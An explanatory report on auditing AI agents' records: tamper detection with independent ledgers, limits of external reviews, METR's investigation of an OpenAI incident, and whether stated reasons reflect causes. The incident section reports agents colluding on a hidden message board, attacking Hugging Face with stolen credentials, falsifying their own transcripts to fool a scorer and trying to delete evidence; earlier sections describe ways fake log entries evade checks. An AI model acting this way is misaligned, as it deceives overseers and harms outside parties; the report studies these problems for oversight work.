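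The three reader models were much worse at judging their own evidence. A program labelled each passage they quoted as written by the agent, by the harness when it filed a tool's output, or by somebody outside the harness. A passage counted as corroborated if the agent hadn't written it. This is a generous standard, because a harness can also misreport a tool's output. By this measure, 69%, 41% and 48% of the models' citations were corroborated, but the models estimated 87%, 96% and 94%.

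Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap there would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. Human annotators agreed with the program's labels on 82 of 100 sampled citations, so labelling errors probably don't explain gaps of this size. An AI reviewer of the supplier record could make the same mistake if it found "A often delivers late" in both the reason field and the agent's closing summary, and reported that two pieces of evidence support the claim.

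To test whether readers notice tampering, Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 records. Each change removed an item, rewrote one, or added one that never happened. They kept improving the changes until a Claude model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
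|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but most of its alarms would be false if alterations were rare. In a set of 10,000 records with 100 altered, it would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag about 4,160, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. About 9% of Claude's would be right. The human readers were volunteers who knew the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

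Missing items were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the runs. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the incomplete records from the honest ones.

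An added sentence was easier to catch, at least for a reader looking for one. The sentence claimed the tests had passed, although the record contained no test output. Claude flagged it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the false sentence every time as the agent's own report. A reviewer who reads a record to understand a decision may miss problems they would have caught if told to doubt the record.

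### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party or component outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same events. In Dai and colleagues' version, a separate program keeps a ledger at two points the harness can't avoid, its traffic with the model and its activity on the computer. At the second point, the program records every process started and every file changed. The ledger is a hash chain with a public timestamp, but each row's hash leaves out the row's recorded time, so the database's owner could change that time without breaking the chain.

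Another program then compares the ledger with the record. If something appears only in the ledger, the harness left it out of the record, and if something appears only in the record, somebody invented or rewrote it.

The fairest test used the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, because the researchers had fixed all the comparison rules before those runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 invented items, 16 of 17 rewritten ones and 29 of 30 omissions. It wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, and those items really were missing. It failed to report four other SWE-agent records with missing calls, so the method can overlook omissions even in traffic it has access to.

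The comparison found 109 alterations in 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs, which the researchers had not used to write the rules. The false-alarm rate is less clear because it depends on the exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write and that never passes through the model. The comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, and 1 after they read the records and added more. Most of the difference came from one harmless pattern, in which a harness saves the output of the last tool call but never sends it back to the model. An auditor working with a new record format should at first expect a false-alarm rate closer to 37 in 115.

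A comparison that never raises false alarms might be too lenient, so Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks. The program flagged every one. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false items that would pass. The original check caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed 35 that reused genuine text. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

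Giving the ledger to a reader helped much less. Model readers who had both accounts named the fault about as often as before, and most of what they cited from the ledger was still the agent's own words. Although the researchers didn't ask these readers to look for alterations, a firm that gives its auditor a second log without reconciling it with the first may gain very little.

All these results come from short programming tasks run by one research team, which also designed the alterations. The team recorded its predictions before each of the later experiments, reports that 45 of 59 held, and lists the failures. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for an agent that runs for days or places orders with outside companies.

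### What the second writer can't see

A harness can mislead the model as well as the auditor. If it reports to the model that a failed test passed and writes the same thing in its own record, that record will agree with the ledger of model traffic because both contain the same false result. Dai and colleagues built such a case, and the false report occurred in 11 of 14 runs. A ledger of model traffic alone would have missed all 11, but theirs exposed them because its other half had stored the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. The ledger raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

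The comparison doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so if somebody changes that output, a reviewer can compare it only with the exit code in the ledger.

A second writer also can't establish whether a statement about the outside world is true. For the supplier record, a reviewer could use a ledger to confirm that the model received two quotes and wrote "A often delivers late", but would need delivery records to check whether that was true.

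The ledger can also miss anything that bypasses it. Dai and colleagues cut off every other network route during the GPT-5.5 runs, and no outside connection succeeded. Such isolation is harder for a purchasing agent that has to browse suppliers' websites and send emails. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes witnesses at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each witness numbers the entries on its channel, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels that a witness covers, a limitation stated in the proposal.

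### Who should keep the second account

How a reviewer can check a record depends on whom they distrust. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the harness write hash-chained records to a store that the agent can't modify. It explicitly excludes cases where the harness is compromised or the operator can rewrite the store. This design is reasonable for a firm diagnosing its own agent's mistakes, but it gives no independent check to a customer who doubts the firm.

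Zhao recommends that each deployment name a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely reconcile the two writers' records. The second writer could be a gateway run by another team in the same firm. An internal auditor might accept this, since the purchasing department can't edit the IT department's logs. A supplier in a dispute with the firm has less reason to accept it, because both departments answer to the same management.

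Dai and colleagues' ledger has a similar weakness, because the operator who runs the database could rewrite it. But the model provider keeps its own copy of each call, which the operator can't change. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers checked only one provider. Its copies cover what the model received and wrote, so they wouldn't show whether an order reached B.

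The services an agent uses could also act as second writers. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that these services issue receipts for the agent's actions and place them in a log that outside witnesses co-sign. In the supplier case, B's receipt would expose a false price in the firm's record. But an agent that acts without calling such a service leaves no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. The log's operator could also withhold receipts, or a service could collude with the agent's operator to issue false ones. If the owner loses the private key, all past receipts become unreadable.

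The direct overhead is modest. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. Their implementation stored 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger keeps each rewrite. Passing a call through the logging program added about a millisecond. Each record format needed 15 to 26 lines of comparison rules plus its exemptions, and somebody would have to update these whenever a harness changed its format. The ledger is also another copy of everything the model saw, which may be a greater concern than storage if the agent handles medical or personnel files.

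A purchasing department may not need a full ledger at first. Each month, it could compare the agent's log with the supplier invoices and bank payment records it already receives. This would expose an order to supplier C that the harness never logged, once C was paid, but it wouldn't reveal a refused tool call or a rewritten reason.

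## What access, time and tools a reviewer needs

An auditor needs access to the agent's log, the invoices and the bank payments, and enough time to compare them. If the purchasing department picks forty orders for the auditor to examine, it can leave out the unlogged order to supplier C.

### The parts of independence

A reviewer can be independent in one respect and not in another. Suppose the firm hires an outside auditor to examine its purchasing agent. If the firm sets the questions, it can allow one about approvals but exclude one about unlogged orders. If it selects the records, it can withhold the unfavorable ones. If it can redact the findings, its customers may read a report that the auditor wouldn't have written. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year also has a reason to be lenient. Independence also depends on whether the auditor can query the agent, because an auditor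 who has only the log would have to guess, for example, whether the agent still picks B when A cuts its price.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines kept the review's scope narrow, and under a nondisclosure agreement METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review.

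Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a review with better access and closer financial ties. Anthropic says evaluators from the consultancy Accenture will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and talk to staff. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but an outsider can't tell how much the business relationship influenced a favourable report.

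### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

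Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms they worked under.

The review covered seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, so OpenAI didn't write the list alone. But the agreement left out other topics from that proposal, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances,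 and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI therefore can't cite the report as evidence that the attack was a one-off or that the problem is solved.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. A short summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the period as only 7 to 13 July, and press reports also describe a single week. Either way, the investigation left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

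The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so some appear there only as paraphrases. It also removed details of how it had trained the main model. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Other reviewers could include a similar statement. Readers still wouldn't see what the company removed, but they would know whether the reviewers thought it mattered, as long as the company couldn't edit the statement too.

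METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the analysis. METR estimates that this use would have cost about $400,000.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the investigators couldn't query it. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This limited what the investigators could conclude about causes. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and METR thinks this drove them to look for ways to cheat. One way to test this would be to give the same model solvable tasks and see whether it still joined the attack, but nobody could run that test.

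They also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they had to request datasets. They asked nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and how the company had compiled the datasets.

### How much of the record they saw

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more, and during the first two-day visit they received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

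OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. That is a sensible way to find the most serious actions quickly, but it can't show how many other agents took part or what they were doing.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one. Financial auditors test records for completeness in the same way. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the search found who wrote three of them.

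OpenAI repeated the test on those fifteen and then on a larger sample. After OpenAI supplied more transcripts for the third visit, METR drew a new sample of 100.

| Who searched | Transcripts | Messages | Traced to a writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, second visit | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 |
| OpenAI | Same | Same 15 | 6 |
| OpenAI | Same | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
| METR, third visit | About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 |

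OpenAI concluded that the first selection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data after their first visit. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, and the investigators agreed to continue with the data they had if they could describe the gaps. After the tracing test measured those gaps, OpenAI collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. Some were already in the first selection, and the two sets combined held about 1,300 transcripts.

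In the final test, the AI agent traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact actions that wrote them. For another six, it found only the agent responsible or an agent whose script had posted the message. Some of the transcripts for those six broke off too early, and others had lost a stretch of activity when the agent's working environment reset. It couldn't trace the last message at all.

METR inferred from this that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, because with one miss in 100, a standard 95% confidence interval goes down to about 94.5%. With seven misses, the interval for captured activity runs from about 86% to 97%. The second figure is consistent with METR's separate estimate that resets had wiped 3% to 4% of these agents'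 activity.

The test could find missing transcripts only for agents that had posted on this board, so it could not detect a missing transcript from an agent that joined the attack without posting there. Agents also used other channels, including files on outside services, which METR believes carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

Both sources also came from OpenAI. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw no attempt succeed, though they had no transcripts from those last days.

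The extra data and time changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of which would still have passed a hash-chain check. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out better-hidden ones.

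If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and wouldn't have mentioned the falsified entries.

### When nobody can read everything

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, the average transcript would contain roughly 750,000 words and take about 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 of them would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

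The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By the third visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in just over three minutes. Checking the results was much slower. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches for particular behaviours across the whole dataset, but for three of them they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

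The AI analysts also made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A few comparisons in METR's report give some idea of how often the searches went wrong:

- In the first tracing test, the AI analyst found the writers of 3 messages out of 15, and OpenAI's more detailed search found 6. The first search had missed at least half of those it could have found.
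- A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned 10 cases, of which the investigators judged 3 to 6 to be real.
- The search for falsified entries missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.
- A strict search found that at least 20% of agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other attempts to fool the scorer, gave about 50%.

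The first three are errors, and the fourth mostly reflects what the investigators asked for. None of them gives a general error rate for AI-assisted reading, because they come from a handful of cases in one unusually complicated incident. The team also noticed them only where it could check the answers against something else.

The work was more reliable where the team could check it against known answers. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so an AI analyst wrote a program to estimate them from moments when an agent saw a clock. The team tested the program by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and comparing each with the program's estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, and the test was a weak check on long stretches without a clock. The team still knew roughly how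 far to trust the estimates, but not how far to trust a summary of what an agent had been trying to do.

Reviewers can check searches in a similar way, by having people read a random sample of what the AI did *not* flag. Suppose an AI analyst goes through 10,000 passages and flags 100, all correctly. People then read 200 of the other 9,900 and find two more cases. That suggests the analyst missed about 99 cases and found only about half of the total. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that 100 is not the full count.

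#### Analysts that sympathise with their subjects

In its summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in an interview quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

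METR found no evidence that either analyst was lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. A model from another developer would have less reason to protect them, though it could still make the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues tested readers from three companies, and all the readers overestimated how well their evidence was corroborated.

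Better instructions helped a little. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also says that such an investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. That seems right, given the volume. The shortage of time, which was largely OpenAI's decision, therefore also made the findings less reliable, because the team had to accept summaries it would otherwise have checked.

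### The critics' case and the investigators' reply

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. According to Fortune (2026), he compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only days to read the documents.

The comparison is fair about the time but less fair about the evidence, since the investigators received more than a thousand transcripts with the raw chains of thought, far more than outsiders usually see. OpenAI says it encrypted the main model rather than deleting it, so a later investigator with enough authority might still be able to use it.

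METR's report contains better evidence for the critics. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their substantive claims. But an investigator who relies on companies for future invitations has a reason to soften a report even if nobody asks them to, and readers can't tell which sentences were affected.

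Their main reply is that OpenAI shared more when they asked. It invited them back twice, supplied the wider selection and made staff available during a busy period. They call the exercise an excellent precedent and argue that bringing in outsiders while the company's own inquiry is still under way is very valuable. They had also agreed not to delay publication over the missing data as long as they could describe what was missing.

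Both sides can be right because they are mostly talking about different things. The critics are right that OpenAI controlled what the investigation could cover and what the public could read, but that doesn't make the findings false. Several are embarrassing for OpenAI. The company helped show that its first selection of transcripts held only about 30% of the activity, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted a whitewash. The report is good evidence of what the agents did on the message board that week, but it gives much less evidence of why they did it and none of whether OpenAI handled the incident well.

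### What accident investigators can do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress funds, investigates air accidents. Federal law allows it to enter the site, examine the wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines usually take part because their engineers know the aircraft best, but the NTSB leads the investigation and decides the report's conclusions.

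METR's reliance on OpenAI staff to explain the data wasn't unusual, but METR could only request data. When OpenAI replied in early August that the broader dataset would take too long, the investigators had to accept that or leave. An accident investigator could have demanded the data and waited for it. Major air accident investigations often take more than a year, and the airline can't end one by not inviting the investigators back.

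Companies reasonably worry about exposing secrets. A full account of the Hugging Face attack might help a competitor copy OpenAI's training methods or help a criminal repeat the break-in. Air accident investigators also handle trade secrets, but the law limits what they may disclose, and the manufacturer doesn't have final approval of the report. An independent body could decide what to disclose about AI incidents in the same way.

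Before this investigation began, METR had set out what it would want from an investigation. According to The Decoder, its proposal includes a root-cause analysis to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would fix it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with shorter ones first to give the public the basic facts.

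No US law yet requires companies to allow this. Even reporting such incidents is voluntary, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam told reporters, according to The Indian Express, and he wants to make it mandatory. AI companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors, but Tom's Guide notes that they still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

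OpenAI's next round of reviews improves some of the terms and keeps others. In November 2026, the company announced assessments by the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work inside the company for four months, compared with METR's six days. But OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and it can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed, which would have included access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but it takes most of these terms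 from the organisations' own announcements.

More time would let Apollo read more and check more of what its AI tools report, but it wouldn't help with records that OpenAI withholds. For those, Apollo would need something like METR's tracing test, with a list of events from a source that OpenAI doesn't control.

The purchasing firm can arrange this more easily than OpenAI, because its suppliers and bank already keep such lists. The firm could let the auditor get invoices directly from suppliers, choose which orders to examine, add questions during the audit and publish a list of anything the firm refused to provide. If the auditor asks for the order to supplier C and the firm refuses, customers will at least know about the refusal.

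## Recorded reasons and the actual causes of a decision

Suppose the auditor gets everything they ask for, the supplier record is genuine, and the log is complete. The reason field contains "A often delivers late". The auditor now knows that the agent wrote this sentence, but not yet whether it chose B for that reason. Most readers will conclude that it did.

### From a stated reason to a cause

To get from the sentence to the cause, a reader has to assume four things:

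- The entry is authentic: the agent wrote the reason and nobody changed it.
- The agent had the reason before it made the choice.
- Changing the reason would have changed the choice.
- No unstated factor did the work.

The field is not authentic if somebody rewrites it, or if the harness stores another model's summary as the agent's own words. Hash chains and second writers help protect its authenticity.

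The assumption about timing fails if the agent learned of A's late deliveries only after it had ordered. A reviewer can often check this from the timestamps in the log. A reviewer will find it harder to rule out that the model had in effect already settled on B when it wrote its reason, even if it wrote the reason before the tool call. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) cites research in which models had encoded their final answer before their reasoning text began.

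A post-hoc rationalisation is a reason composed to fit a decision already reached on other grounds. The time at which a reason was written doesn't settle whether it is a rationalisation. An agent that places an order could explain its choice correctly an hour later, or rationalise it a second before placing the order.

The third assumption fails if the agent would have ordered from B anyway. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes and cites a fallen tree. If the tree caused the manoeuvre, the car should drive straight on when the tree isn't there. The same test for the purchasing agent would change what it had read about A. A's actual punctuality matters only if the agent knew about it, since a false rumour can cause a choice just as a fact can.

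The last assumption fails if, for example, the agent picked B because the quote tool listed B first. This assumption is the hardest to establish because a reviewer who rules out one possible cause, such as list position, always has others to check, such as an email from B's salesman or the wording of the instructions.

The log and outside records can support the first two assumptions. They provide little evidence for the other two, because a record describes one run, in which the stated reason and every unstated factor were present together.

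### Faithful, plausible, complete and useful reasons

Reasoning is faithful if it matches what caused the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how reasoning can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a program that learns from explanations written by people to explain another model's decisions. The program gets good at writing what a person would say, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to how the other model decided.

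They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A less plausible explanation might have made the judge suspicious.

A faithful reason can also be a bad one. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, which warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. If the agent chose B because it believed a false rumour about A's late deliveries, the stated reason "A often delivers late" is faithful but untrue.

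A practical standard is to record every factor that made a difference to the choice and bears on the reviewer's question. Nobody could record every factor that made a difference, since these include background conditions such as B's website being online that morning.

Reasons can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, but users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations. Similarly, if a purchasing agent's reasons tended to get vague when it chose badly, a reviewer could use vagueness as a warning sign without believing any of the reasons.

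Reasoning can also be useful by improving the decision itself, and Foutter and colleagues call such reasoning "functional." Mendi and Bent found that asking a small open model for reasoning can change its decisions, so a firm that starts requiring reasons may end up auditing an agent that behaves differently than before.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. A firm might find that its agent's reasons are reliable when one supplier is clearly worse and unreliable when the offers are close. Ratings of the reasons by experienced buyers wouldn't show this, because they measure plausibility. The available measurements are all indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*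 (2026) notes that their results can vary between tasks and models.

### Hard cases

Suppose B is also on the firm's list of preferred suppliers. For one agent, either A's lateness or B's preferred status is enough reason to choose B. Another agent considers only preferred status. Both record their reason as "A often delivers late". The table shows what each agent would order if it had read different information.

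| What the agent has read | Agent that responds to both | Agent that responds only to preferred status |
|---|---|---|
| A is late, B is preferred | B | B |
| A is punctual, B is preferred | B | B |
| A is late, B isn't preferred | B | A |
| A is punctual, B isn't preferred | A | A |

If a reviewer reruns the order with a punctual A, both agents still choose B. The reviewer would be wrong to conclude from this that lateness had no influence on the agent that responds to both lateness and the preferred list. The reviewer can tell the agents apart only by first taking B off the preferred list. Requiring that a change in the reason alone would have changed the choice is therefore too strict, because a backup reason can produce the same choice even when the reason being tested was real. Even the full table doesn't show which reason the first agent used on the day, since it may have checked the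 preferred list and stopped there.

A true reason can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent ordered from B because A was often late and B's salesman had promised a discount on the next order, and it would have ordered from A if either had been untrue. The record mentions only the lateness. That reason is faithful and passes the test of changing it, since the agent would have chosen A if A had been punctual. Whether the omission matters depends on the reviewer, but it matters a lot if the firm forbids its buyers to consider such offers.

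Suppose the firm's policy supplies approved phrases and the agent copies "delivery risk" into its record. If the agent compared delivery histories and then picked the phrase that fit, the record is faithful to its reasoning even though the wording is copied. Another agent might enter "delivery risk" whenever it passes over the cheapest offer, because the form would reject a blank field. A reviewer can't tell the two agents apart from one record, but might be able to from a year of records. If the phrase also appears on orders where the cheaper supplier had never been late, the reviewer has good reason to doubt it on every order.

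The agent that favours whichever supplier is listed first is harder to catch. The tool happens to list B first, so the agent orders from B and records that A is often late. That reason is true, plausible and allowed by the policy, and B delivers on time. But the agent would have ordered from A if the tool had returned the same two quotes in the opposite order.

Checking that the parts of a record agree with each other wouldn't reveal whether the recorded reasoning caused the action. Foutter and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that a policy that actually computes its actions from its reasoning will produce consistent reasoning. The converse doesn't hold, because a system can write consistent reasoning and compute its action without using it.

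### The same problem in people

Like the list-order agent, people can be influenced by position without reporting it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly, virtually everybody denied that position might have influenced them.

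In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Learning pairs such as "ocean-moon" raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from roughly 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, yet they explained their answers with remarks such as "My mother uses Tide".

People also credited causes that had no effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact.

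Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices, but infer a plausible cause and report that. On this account, people are right when the real cause is obvious and sounds like a reason, but wrong when it is something like an item's position on a table. The explanation sounds sensible in both cases, so a reader can't tell whether it is correct.

They acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Some factors may have been necessary for a choice without being its main cause, in which case people who named another cause could have been right. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes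 further, arguing that the original review of earlier research was selective and that the subjects may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stocking study asked about the wrong thing. People may be able to observe their own process of deciding even if they don't know what caused the decision. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor, who wants to know the causes.

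The best evidence that people can report what drove their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices did, which suggests they weren't merely inferring them from their own behaviour. They were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes into a choice.

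These findings can be reconciled because the studies asked about different things. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people knew they were weighing, and about a pattern over 100 choices, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about single choices and factors that hardly anybody would count as a reason. A supplier's position in a list is much more like the factors Nisbett and Wilson asked about.

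#### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to give reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain their choice. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time (13%) and at most 26% by any measure.

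Participants' explanations for faces they had rejected were about as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for faces they had chosen. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have caused the original choice. A few described the face the participant had originally picked. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

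Perhaps people noticed the switches and were too polite to complain. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but a later experiment suggests that people often notice without saying so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version with colour photographs and asked 41 participants afterwards which pictures had been switched. Participants identified 83% of the switches they hadn't mentioned at the time. Their pupils had also widened at the switched pictures, a sign of surprise. In a second experiment that used faces, participants later identified only 29% of the switches they hadn't mentioned, and some of those may have been guesses.

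This is a serious objection to the claim that people are blind to their own choices, but a much weaker reason to trust the explanations they give. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a switch, mostly because they took the switches to be part of the experiment, and eight of those ten said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. They seem to have known which picture they had chosen but justified the other one because someone asked them to. A required reason field in a harness is the same kind of request.

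None of these experiments involved AI, and a language model's explanations may be wrong in other ways. But the experiments make it hard to treat a fluent, specific explanation as strong evidence of what caused a decision, even when the speaker is sincere.

### Is a good justification enough?

One could reply that an auditor doesn't need to know what caused a decision. Mathematicians accept a proof if each step is valid, even if its author first guessed the result in a dream. The firm could likewise check whether A really is often late and whether a punctual delivery was worth 500 euros. It can't check the inner workings of a model that way, and it has never required its human buyers to show what caused their decisions. A buyer who has a hunch about B and then finds good grounds for the order hasn't obviously done anything wrong.

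This position is strong for anyone judging a single purchase. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification as one of several purposes of human explanation, which also include assigning blame and checking whether someone understands a subject correctly. A reason that justifies an order well may be useless for those other purposes.

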